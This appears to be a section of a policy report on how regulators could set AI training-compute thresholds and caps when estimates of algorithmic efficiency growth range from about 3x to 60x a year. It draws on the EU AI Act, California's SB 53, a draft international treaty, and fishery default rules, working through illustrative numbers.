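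Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the results of 38 benchmarks on one scale and assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share algorithms and data. The growth rate of b comes from the most capable models. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The weak point is k, which is estimated from only 12 models. Using Llama 2 alone gives 4x a year and using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20x, and the full range is 1x to 50x.

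The highest figures measure how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls, which Aaron Scher (2025) estimated in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for halting the development of superhuman AI. For each of a series of scores on a benchmark index, he tracked successive records for the least compute used to reach that score, and fitted a line through the records from 2023 to 2025. The median rate was 16x a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was 57x. Rates for individual scores ranged from 2x to 30,000x, and one commenter called the method unreliable for that reason. Scher did not rely on the headline figures either, and his overall estimate for the following year was 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

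Catching up is probably faster than advancing the frontier. Latecomers know the goal is reachable, and they can train on the output of stronger models, a technique called distillation. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, while Scher included them. His data also include reasoning models, which use extra compute when they answer questions, but he counted only training compute.

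Work from 2026 has not narrowed the range. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives 3.2x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 6.8x, but this estimate comes from the falling price of running models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI's newsletter, gives a best guess of 10x for all training compute, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. Its author, who contributed to some of the earlier estimates, describes the evidence as shoddy. He also reports that recalculating the 2024 study's interval with newer data gives a much wider one, 1.5x to 64x.

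Differences between developers may matter more to a regulator than the exact growth rate. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that developers differ by up to 61x in the compute they need to reach the same capability. A regulator therefore could not use even a perfect estimate of the average to convert one company's FLOP into effective compute.

Efficiency gains also seem to depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared an older type of language model with the transformer, the design behind current ones. According to Epoch AI, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Much of the measured progress may therefore come from applying a few ideas in ever larger training runs. If so, a cap that stopped training runs from growing would also slow efficiency gains.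 But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that researchers who could not use more compute might develop algorithms that work well in small runs. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues can't settle this, since they stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, one ten-millionth of the EU's threshold for the riskiest models.

The table shows how much compute it would take to match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP if each rate held.

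| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year (FLOP) | After two years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 6x | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 16x | 6.3 × 10²³ | 3.9 × 10²² |
| 60x | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²¹ |

After two years the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 400. A regulator who wanted to keep a threshold at the same level of capability would have to choose a figure between the two.

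### Thresholds that trigger duties

A threshold can trigger duties for the developer or forbid the training altogether. The EU and California use the first kind.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is treated as posing a systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP or if the European Commission designates it, as Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains. The 10²⁵ test is a presumption, so a developer can try to rebut it. Article 51 of the Act also lets the Commission amend the figure to keep up with advances in technology, such as better algorithms.

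This arrangement doesn't require an estimate of efficiency. If the Commission has no figure it trusts, the threshold stays where it is. This is less serious because the Commission can also designate a model based on what it does, even if its training used less than 10²⁵ FLOP. But someone first has to notice the model, and by then the developer has already trained it.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute for the largest training runs is growing about 5x a year and that the largest have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. More models therefore cross the EU's threshold each year, including some well behind the leaders, while the models just below it become more capable. A regulator should raise the threshold to supervise only the leading developers, or lower it to supervise every model above a certain level of danger. A better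 estimate of efficiency would help with the second aim but would not settle which aim to choose.

#### When the compute itself is unknown

The EU has a default for a missing compute figure when a company modifies someone else's model, but it covers raw compute, not effective compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

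Often the company does not know how much compute it took to train the original model. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that if the company cannot estimate the figure, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for an original model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives a slightly different condition, that the company "cannot be expected to know, or estimate" the value.

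Suppose a company modifies a model without systemic risk whose training took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the company knows this figure, it can use up to 10²⁴ FLOP before it becomes a provider. If it doesn't know, the limit is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, 30 times lower. The default normally makes the rule stricter because it treats the original as the smallest model in its class. It is looser for a model that the Commission has designated as having systemic risk even though its training took less than 10²⁵ FLOP. For a designated model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the default would be twice the true limit.

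This gives the company a reason to find out the real number, much as a buffer that shrinks as knowledge improves gives fishers a reason to support surveys. The original model's developer has no such reason to publish the number, although companies might come to prefer models whose developers publish it.

This default has little effect for now. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the one-third mark. A company that does reach it mainly has to document its changes. The default also doesn't adjust for efficiency, even though a company with better methods or data can change a model more with the same compute.

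#### California

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes made after the original training run. Developers must publish a transparency report, and those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for these documents and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

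From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. The department can recommend changes, but the Legislature has to pass them. If experts disagree about efficiency, the department can recommend nothing, or the Legislature can ignore its advice. In either case, the compute threshold stays at 10²⁶ operations.

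The revenue test reduces one drawback of leaving the threshold unchanged. As compute becomes cheaper, smaller companies will cross the threshold, but they will have only the lighter duties. The test does not help when a small company is unusually efficient, because its model could be as capable as those of the large developers and still fall under the lighter duties, or under none if its training compute stays below 10²⁶.

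An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have given officials more of this power. A state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, according to the digest of the California Legislature's *SB 1047*. If the agency had not adopted a regulation by 1 January 2027, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would explicitly have kept the original definition in force until the agency adopted one. SB 53 also keeps its original definition when nobody acts, but changing the number requires a new law.

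The vetoed bill also used a threshold in dollars. Fine-tuning someone else's model counted only if it cost more than $10 million at average cloud prices, adjusted for inflation. Such a threshold rises in FLOP whenever computing gets cheaper, without anyone deciding to raise it. Because efficiency is also improving, the capability developers can reach below the threshold grows for both reasons.

### Thresholds tied to the largest training run

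A regulator could tie the threshold to the largest training run so far, for example at a tenth of its compute, instead of fixing a number. The regulator would then need no estimate of efficiency and no yearly review. The EU's one-third rule applies this idea on a smaller scale, since it compares the compute used to modify a model with the compute used to train the original.

A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run works fairly well for duties meant only for the leading developers. If the largest run grows 5x a year, so does the threshold, and the rules keep covering roughly the same group. But such a threshold tracks danger poorly. Suppose the largest run is 10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold is 10²⁵. If the largest run grows 5x over the next year and efficiency improves 3x, a model just under the new threshold will have 15 times the effective compute of one just under the old threshold.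 Under a fixed threshold, it would have three times as much.

If the rule were used as a cap and nobody could exceed the largest run so far, raw compute would stay at the record from the day the rule began, while efficiency kept growing. If developers could go up to twice the record, each new record would raise the cap, and a developer who wanted a higher cap next year would have a reason to set a new record.

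The regulator also has to know how much compute the largest training run so far used. Epoch AI notes that researchers often don't know how much compute a model took, and Scher had to leave out some leading proprietary models because no good estimate existed. Without mandatory reporting, this kind of threshold would need its own default for when the largest run is secret.

### Caps that forbid training

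Mistakes matter more when the threshold is a cap. If a threshold for duties is too high, some developer fails to publish a report, and regulators can correct that later. A cap that is too high may allow someone to train a model that is too dangerous to exist. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) argues that governments could not verify that every copy of such a model had been deleted. Restricting its use would also be hard, because a model that took 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few.

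*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early proposal that would ban training above a level that governments agree on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty with specific numbers, for a coalition led by the United States and China.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule in the draft |
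|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors from both the US and China must approve the run in advance |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Forbidden |

A technical body could allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they deal with this in three ways. First, they set the cap low, below the compute of several models that existed in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Second, they try to stop efficiency from growing. The draft restricts research into better algorithms, and training runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list. Third, they let the coalition change the numbers.

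The research restrictions are the most controversial part. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea but argue that the alternative is worse. If efficiency keeps growing, the cap has to keep falling, and the authorities have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, eventually including home computers. Barnett agrees that governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He adds that compute limits would probably become unworkable once a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model.

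Restrictions on research can't undo progress that happens before a treaty takes effect. The draft's argument assumes progress of 3x a year. If negotiations took two years, matching what 10²⁴ FLOP achieved at the start would then take about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which is well inside the range that inspectors control. A month after the draft appeared, Scher put catch-up progress at 20x a year. At that rate, it would take 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and a training run of that size needs no approval.

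The limit on unmonitored hardware would not help much either. The draft lets anyone keep a cluster equivalent to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips without monitoring. Running at half their top speed, those chips would need about four years for 10²⁴ FLOP, but less than four days for 2.5 × 10²¹. The smaller figure assumes that the 20x rate, which is very uncertain, holds for two years. The rate also applies only to capabilities that someone has already reached, which other developers can then reach with less compute, partly by distilling existing models.

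#### Who can lower the cap

Negotiators could set lower thresholds before the treaty took effect. After that, the head of the technical body would propose changes to an executive council, which at first would consist of the US and China. The council would decide by consensus, so a threshold would stay the same if members disagreed. In an urgent case the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

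Suppose American scientists think efficiency is growing 20x a year and Chinese scientists think it is growing 3x. The head of the technical body, persuaded by the Americans, cuts the cap to a twentieth of its current level. If China refuses to approve the cut, the old cap returns a month later. As with the krill subarea shares, a single member can end the tighter rule by withholding consent.

Under the draft, a worried government could still block individual training runs, because any run above 10²² FLOP needs approval from both countries' inspectors before it can begin. The US could reject every run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP that it considered too risky, even if China refused to lower the cap. The technical body could also pause an approved run if the model showed worrying capabilities during training. Neither step requires the two countries to agree on how fast efficiency is growing.

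Training runs below 10²² FLOP are not subject to approval or pauses, and permanently lowering that threshold also requires consensus. If the higher estimates of catch-up progress are right, dangerous training could fall below the threshold within a few years, and either country could block the change needed to regulate it.

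## Fishery default rules applied to a cap on AI training compute

Nobody seems to have applied fishery default rules to AI training compute before. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a personal blog post, compares overfishing with the race to build artificial general intelligence, but it covers whether rivals will cooperate, not how to set a limit. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) and *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) draw on pollution permits instead. The rest of this section is therefore this report's own reasoning. Its caps, training runs and test results are all illustrative.

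### What corresponds

Compute corresponds to the catch record, and algorithmic efficiency to the unknown size of the stock. The World Economic Forum article notes that cloud providers already meter, log and bill compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies publish accounts of how they use their compute. They think robust auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies try to mislead the auditors. By contrast, estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency range from about 3x to 60x.

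The compute record has its own weakness, because a single total doesn't show what the compute was used for. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* suggests that, at the scale it examined, an extra FLOP of reasoning training raised capability far more than an extra FLOP of pre-training. Two models with the same total can therefore differ a lot in capability.

If governments agreed on efficiency, setting the cap would be simple:

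cap = ceiling on effective compute / efficiency gain since the base year

Suppose governments want to hold effective compute at 10²⁶ FLOP. If efficiency grows 3x a year, it will have grown 9x after two years, so the cap should be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it grows 6x a year, it will have grown 36x, and the cap should be 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A default rule has to set the cap when nobody agrees on how much efficiency has grown, but it can't determine whether 10²⁶ FLOP was the right ceiling.

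A cap on training compute is closer to a limit on fishing effort, such as days at sea, than to a catch limit, because compute is an input and a catch is an output. FAO classes effort limits as input controls. Both kinds of limit become less effective as efficiency improves. *Technological development in fisheries management* estimates that better equipment raises the catching power of commercial boats by 3.2% a year on average, and reports that managers often ignore the increase. The UBC Institute for the Oceans and Fisheries describes an equation that two of its researchers proposed for estimating this growth, which can lead a fleet to deplete a stock even when the fleet looks unchanged on paper.

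Australia's Northern Prawn Fishery is the closest parallel. Managers limit the season, the number of boats and the length of net, but not the catch. Estimated fishing power has risen sixfold since 1970, partly because boats switched from two nets to four (Parker, Deng and colleagues, 2023, *Revision of the NPF fishing power data series and model*). After two decades of work on the estimate, correcting for fishing power is still a major source of uncertainty in managing the fishery. If AI efficiency tripled every year, it would grow sixfold in about 20 months.

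Scientists can allow for such growth in advance. For eastern king prawns, FRDC, an Australian fisheries research body, estimates that the maximum sustainable yield would take 38,002 boat-days of fishing if boats stop improving, and 28,300, about a quarter fewer, if fishing power grows 3% a year. With growth of 3x a year, a compute cap would have to fall by two thirds in the first year.

### What does not correspond

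An average of past catches can be a reasonable starting point for a catch limit because fish stocks regrow, producing a surplus that can be caught. Compute has no comparable surplus, and the size of past training runs mainly shows what developers could afford. Past runs do provide some evidence about safety, because people have already lived with the models they produced. But that evidence applies to the runs' effective compute, which accounts for algorithmic efficiency as well as FLOP, so it does not show that the same number of FLOP is safe with better algorithms.

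Stocks also fluctuate, so a fixed catch limit is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. A fixed compute cap only gets looser, because developers don't unlearn better methods. Barnett classifies continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) calculated how many known techniques researchers could still have discovered under various compute limits, and concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow this progress dramatically. Progress could also speed up. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), developers can use a better algorithm in their next training run, and AI systems may take over much of the research fairly early.

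Managers who allow too large a catch can usually cut it later and let the stock recover, but lowering a compute cap does not remove a model that has already been trained. Getting the cap right on average is therefore not enough, because a 5% chance of a serious overshoot each year becomes about a 40% chance over ten years if the years are independent. The cap also applies to each training run separately, so ten developers could all train up to it, whereas boats share one catch limit.

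Nobody in a fishery knows how many fish there are, but AI developers know a good deal about their own efficiency. They see the compute and test results of every run, and they may hide efficiency gains that would lower the cap. This makes an honest estimate harder to get, but much of the missing information already exists, and a government can demand a company's training logs to obtain it.

### Freezing the cap

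The simplest default leaves the cap at 10²⁶ FLOP until governments accept an estimate. Inspectors only have to count the compute in each run. Effective compute under the cap rises 9x in two years if efficiency grows 3x a year, and 36x if it grows 6x a year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025) recommends that any threshold come with a mechanism for updating it, which this default lacks.

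A freeze still removes the growth that comes from bigger runs. If the largest runs would otherwise grow 5x a year, that growth is a factor of 25 over two years. Without a cap, effective compute would rise 225x in that time at the lower efficiency rate and 900x at the higher one.

How much training a freeze forbids depends on the level at which it starts. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). If that figure is right, a freeze at 10²⁶ would already forbid the largest runs. Once the freeze is in place, developers who want more capable models gain from every month of dispute, because their algorithms improve while the cap stays the same.

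Those subject to a cap can also shift to inputs that it doesn't count. In the late 1980s, managers allowed only three days of Pacific halibut fishing a year. According to World Ocean Review's *Fisheries management*, a vast fleet caught as much in those days as boats had previously caught in a year. Under a cap on training compute, AI developers could instead spend more compute when a model answers questions. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes techniques of this kind that reach frontier capabilities with no additional training compute.

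A frozen cap also leaves officials unsure how to interpret changes under it. The TAF Committee's *Ocean Trawl Fishery Report and Determination*, which covers prawn fishing off New South Wales in 2026–27, describes a stock whose catches rose to 807 and then 955 tonnes. Without a recent assessment or catch-rate data, the committee could not tell whether the prawns had become more abundant or the risk had grown. Similarly, if AI models improved under a frozen cap, the improvement alone would not show whether the cause was better algorithms, uncounted inference, or training on the benchmark questions.

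### Three quarters of the average run

Several US fishery councils set a limit at 75% of average past catch. Applying the same rule to AI training requires only a record of past compute use. If the largest training runs of the last five years used 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the average would be 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the cap would be 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

If efficiency grows 3x a year, it undoes the 25% cut in about three months, or in about two months if it grows 6x a year. Even a 90% cut lasts only about two years at 3x.

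The cap is less than half the compute of last year's run, but it still allows developers to match the capability they have already reached. If training efficiency triples in a year, a developer can match last year's 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP model with 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within the cap.

Relative to the ceiling of 10²⁶, the rule is initially too strict and later too loose. At first it forbids runs that the ceiling would allow, including some more than three times as large as the cap. After 13 months at 3x, or 8 months at 6x, a run at the cap exceeds the ceiling. Developers therefore have some reason to settle the dispute early, and then a growing reason to prolong it.

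A rolling average doesn't solve this. If the next run uses the full 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and replaces the oldest run in the record, the cap rises to 3.3 × 10²⁵. Developers who expect the rule can raise the cap much further. If the last run had used 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the cap would have been twice as high. Governments could prevent this by fixing the reference years before they announce the rule, as the North Pacific council did, but the cap would still loosen every month.

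### Correcting past runs for efficiency

MacCall's depletion-corrected average catch (DCAC) removes the part of past catch that came from shrinking the stock. A similar correction for compute divides the compute used in each past training run by the efficiency gained since then, which gives the compute needed to train an equally capable model today.

| When the run took place | Compute used (FLOP) | Equivalent today at 3x a year | Equivalent today at 6x a year |
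|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years ago | 1 × 10²⁵ | 4.1 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²¹ |
| 4 years ago | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²² |
| 3 years ago | 4 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| 2 years ago | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 year ago | 8 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Average | 4 × 10²⁵ | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |

The latest run makes up 78% of the corrected total at 3x and 89% at 6x. The older runs add little to the total but still count in the number it is divided by, so a longer record lowers the cap and acts as a hidden buffer. At 3x, using three years instead of five raises the cap from 6.8 × 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²⁵ without any new information about efficiency.

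This differs from DCAC, where a longer record makes a bad guess about the stock matter less. In the widow rockfish example, raising the assumed fall in biomass, D, from 0.1 to 0.9 changed the yield by a factor of 2.4. In the compute case, doubling the efficiency rate from 3x to 6x changes the cap by a factor of 2.3, and raising it from 3x to 60x changes the cap by a factor of 25.

The error also compounds. If officials lower the cap each year assuming that efficiency triples, but it grows sixfold, effective compute under the cap doubles every year. A fishery manager who guessed D wrong would not have to repeat the error every year.

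The rule needs the date and compute of each run, which governments could obtain, and the efficiency rate, which experts dispute. It is therefore incomplete as a default, because someone still has to choose the rate that applies until the dispute is settled. If officials use 3x in the meantime, developers with faster progress will want the dispute to continue, while if they use 20x, people who want less training will want it to continue.

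Developers can also inflate the cap with one large run, since doubling the last run raises the cap by 78% at the 3x rate. Because of the averaging, the corrected cap is about a quarter of the compute needed to reproduce last year's best model. Newcomers could not legally train a model as good as the ones incumbents already have, even if those models had proved harmless.

### Repeating a standard training task

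For AI, the equivalent of a survey index would be a standard training task. Auditors would choose a level of performance and regularly measure how much compute it takes to train a model to that level. If it took 10²² FLOP last time and takes 2.5 × 10²¹ now, the cap also falls to a quarter of its previous value, from 10²⁶ to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, before any precautionary multiplier. Because the cap follows these measurements, governments don't have to agree on a long-run growth rate for training efficiency.

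Doug Butterworth, a fisheries scientist interviewed in Pinnock (2026), *Navigating sustainability*, compared two ways of tracking a stock. Catch rates from fishing boats are cheap to collect but can be misleading if the boats move to better grounds. Research surveys are expensive but use the same vessel, gear and timing each time. Published AI models are like the catch rates, because developers decide what to release. Ho and colleagues checked their efficiency estimate by looking for models that matched earlier ones with less compute, but they found too few to tell whether the gains depend on scale. A standard task would be closer to a survey. Auditors would have to keep the performance target and the method of counting compute the same, but allow any training method, because they want to measure improvements in those methods.

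The gain measured on the task can still be wrong. The task has to be small enough to repeat, and efficiency gains may be larger in big runs. If the task shows a 4x gain but the gain at the frontier is 8x, effective compute under the cap doubles. The result also depends on who does the training, because a government team may not know the companies' best methods and a company team has a reason to do badly.

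Auditors could make it harder for companies to cheat by running the task themselves, using code from each company's most recent large run, and by keeping the test questions secret. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest private benchmarks for this reason. They would use capability measurements to adjust a different limit, the minimum share of compute that companies must spend on serving customers and on openly published safety work. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, evidence could also come from inspectors, who would monitor medium-sized runs partly to track algorithmic progress.

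With a yearly test and 3x annual growth, effective compute reaches three times the ceiling just before each new cap takes effect. To stay under the ceiling all year, officials would need a precautionary multiplier of 0.33. With a test every three months, a multiplier of 0.76 would be enough. Frequent small tests would therefore let developers use more compute than rare ones, which gives them a reason to cooperate.

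#### A limit on cuts

If the compute needed for the standard task fell to a quarter and ICES's 30% limit on cuts applied, the cap would drop only from 10²⁶ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 2.8 times the level the test supports. With one 30% cut a year, the effective compute allowed under the cap would still grow 2.1x a year if efficiency grew 3x a year, and 4.2x if it grew 6x. To offset efficiency growth, 30% cuts would have to come about every four months at 3x growth, or every ten weeks at 6x.

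A delayed cut to a catch limit sometimes turns out to have been unnecessary, because a low fish survey may be followed by a high one. This is less likely with a compute cap, because the next efficiency test will probably show a further gain. It makes more sense to limit increases in the cap. If the task suddenly seems to need more compute, the most likely explanation is a poor test, and officials could leave the cap unchanged until they have repeated it.

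Under this rule, nobody gains much from arguing about the growth rate, so people will argue about the test instead. If the old cap applies during a review of the test, developers will ask for many reviews, so the last valid result should stay in effect until the review ends. As long as the test is roughly right, the rule prevents little training beyond what the ceiling itself forbids.

### No large runs until governments accept an estimate

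The equivalent of the central Arctic closure would forbid any training run above a set size, say 10²⁴ FLOP, until governments accept an estimate of efficiency. Lifland and colleagues similarly describe a temporary pause as a stopgap until measures that allow training to resume are ready.

This default needs no efficiency estimate at first, only enough monitoring to find large runs. But it loosens over time, because it also freezes the compute limit, at a lower level, while efficiency keeps growing. Once efficiency has grown 100x, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP reaches 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute. That takes 4.2 years if efficiency grows 3x a year, 2.6 years at 6x and less than 14 months at 60x. The Arctic closure doesn't loosen this way, since a ban on commercial fishing doesn't let boats take more fish each year.

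The drift eventually reverses both sides' incentives. After two years at 3x, accepting the correct estimate would raise the size limit from 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so developers would want to settle the dispute. After 4.2 years, the correct cap is below 10²⁴, and accepting the estimate would lower the limit. Developers would then benefit if the dispute continued, and people worried about AI would want it to end. Governments could avoid this reversal by lowering the size limit on a schedule until they have an estimate.

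A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be highly restrictive at first. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 foundation models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. The limit would forbid new runs of that size, including those with useful and harmless purposes. Developers would have strong reasons to split a run into parts or to improve an old model repeatedly, keeping each step below the limit, so inspectors would have to count all the training in a model's history.

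Governments would also have to decide in advance what counts as accepting an estimate. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to tolerate, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. A government that wants to keep the AI limit could likewise call every estimate too uncertain. To prevent this, governments could name a panel and a deadline, and use the panel's median estimate if they haven't agreed by then.

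### Who gains from a dispute

The table compares the defaults after two years. For the corrected average, officials calculate the cap once, at the start, using the right rate. For the standard task, they test every year, and the figures are for just after the second test.

| Default | Cap (FLOP) | Effective compute at 3x a year | Effective compute at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
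| 75% of average | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |
| Corrected average | 6.8 or 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 6.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Standard task | 1.1 × 10²⁵ or 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Standard task, cuts limited to 30% | 4.9 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 × 10²⁷ |
| No runs above 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |

Developers gain from delay when the default allows more compute than the ceiling would. Because developers also hold most of the evidence, governments are least likely to get it in these cases.

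Governments could reverse this incentive by assuming a high efficiency rate until someone proves a lower one. If they assume 6x a year and the true rate is 3x, the cap after two years is 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 1.1 × 10²⁵, so developers who prove the lower rate could use four times as much compute. The EU's default for modified models creates a similar incentive.

Developers would then have a reason to prove that the rate is low rather than to measure it well. They could publish only the studies that suit them. MacCall's method has the same problem when managers ask fishers how far a stock has declined. Officials should therefore ask for complete training logs instead of finished estimates. They could reward disclosure, for example with a multiplier of 0.9 for companies that open their logs and 0.5 for those that don't.

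Developers also compete with each other, and a common cap in raw FLOP favours whoever has the best algorithms. The most efficient company would want to keep the common cap and keep its algorithms secret. Separate caps for each company would remove that advantage, but a company that reported doubling its efficiency would then have its own cap halved. Under a common cap, the same report would lower its rivals' limit too, so the company would lose somewhat less by reporting honestly.

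### The case for a lenient default

Strict limits can forgo large benefits. In the Northern Prawn Fishery, a government buyback helped cut the fleet from 89 boats in 2005 to 52 in 2009. Wang and Wang (2012), in *A Retrospective Evaluation of Sustainable Yields for Australia’s Northern Prawn Fishery*, calculated that keeping all 89 would have produced about 40% more catch from 2006 to 2009 and A$17 million more profit, before crew costs. The cut was mainly meant to raise long-term profit, so it is only partly an example of precaution. Wang and Wang also conceded that overcaution may have been reasonable, given how often overfishing has caused collapses.

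Their estimate barely depended on the efficiency rate. Assuming that fishing power had grown 2.5% a year since 1992, or an average of 1.5%, changed the fleet that would produce MSY from 272 boats to 271. For compute, using 6x a year instead of 3x changes the right cap by a factor of four within two years. Assuming too high a rate would therefore restrict useful training far more than a similar mistake would restrict fishing.

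Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are not certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm, especially if governments regulate badly. They want rules to target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to cost little if the danger turns out to be small. A low cap on all training would meet neither condition. Sacks objected that the 10²⁵ proposal, which concerned safety rules and not a ban, would impose costs on smaller developers and help the richest laboratories.

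A low cap is also harder to enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Running at half their peak speed, 1,000 such chips would take about two months to use 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the cap falls that far, honest developers give up training that others can still do in secret. Governments can also lose the cooperation they need if they cut the cap without convincing evidence. *Casting a wider net* (Allen, 2026) says that fishers often regard precautionary quota cuts as arbitrary when the cuts don't match what they see at sea.

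Finally, capability increases by less than an overshoot in effective compute suggests, because in the model used by Ho and colleagues it grows only with the logarithm of compute. Even a freeze removes the growth that comes from bigger runs, which would give society more time to adapt while researchers continue to use better models, including for safety research.

### The case for a strict default

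The strict side mainly argues that a cap set too low is easier to correct than one set too high. Governments can raise a low cap, and developers can then train the model they had postponed. Even if the cap stayed fixed at a tenth of the right level, better algorithms would bring developers to the same capability about two years late if efficiency improved 3x a year, or 15 months late at 6x. That delay could be a serious loss if the model would have helped to cure a disease. But a cap set too high may lead to a dangerous model that nobody can recall.

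Algorithmic progress strengthens the argument for a strict default cap. As algorithms improve, developers can do more with the same compute, so the burden of a strict cap shrinks even if negotiators do nothing. A lenient cap also loosens over time, but it starts at a level that already leaves no margin. Lowering it later would hurt developers who have built data centres and business plans around it, and a single government that sides with them could block the change if the rules require consensus.

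The difficulty of enforcing a strict cap is a weaker reason for a lenient default than it first seems. As training becomes more efficient, small hidden runs become more dangerous, whatever the legal cap is. A higher cap is easier to enforce, but it does not make those runs safer. A strict default would at least require governments to look for hidden chips early, while a dangerous run still needs a large data centre.

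How strict the cap should be at first depends largely on whether there would be warning signs before a dangerous model appeared. If harm grew gradually with capability, officials could start with a lenient cap and tighten it when problems appeared, much as fishery managers do when a survey shows a stock declining. They would need to act quickly, because if effective compute under the cap grows 6x a year, it grows about 2.4x during a six-month delay. If the first clear sign of danger were a model that people could already copy, it would be too late to tighten the cap.
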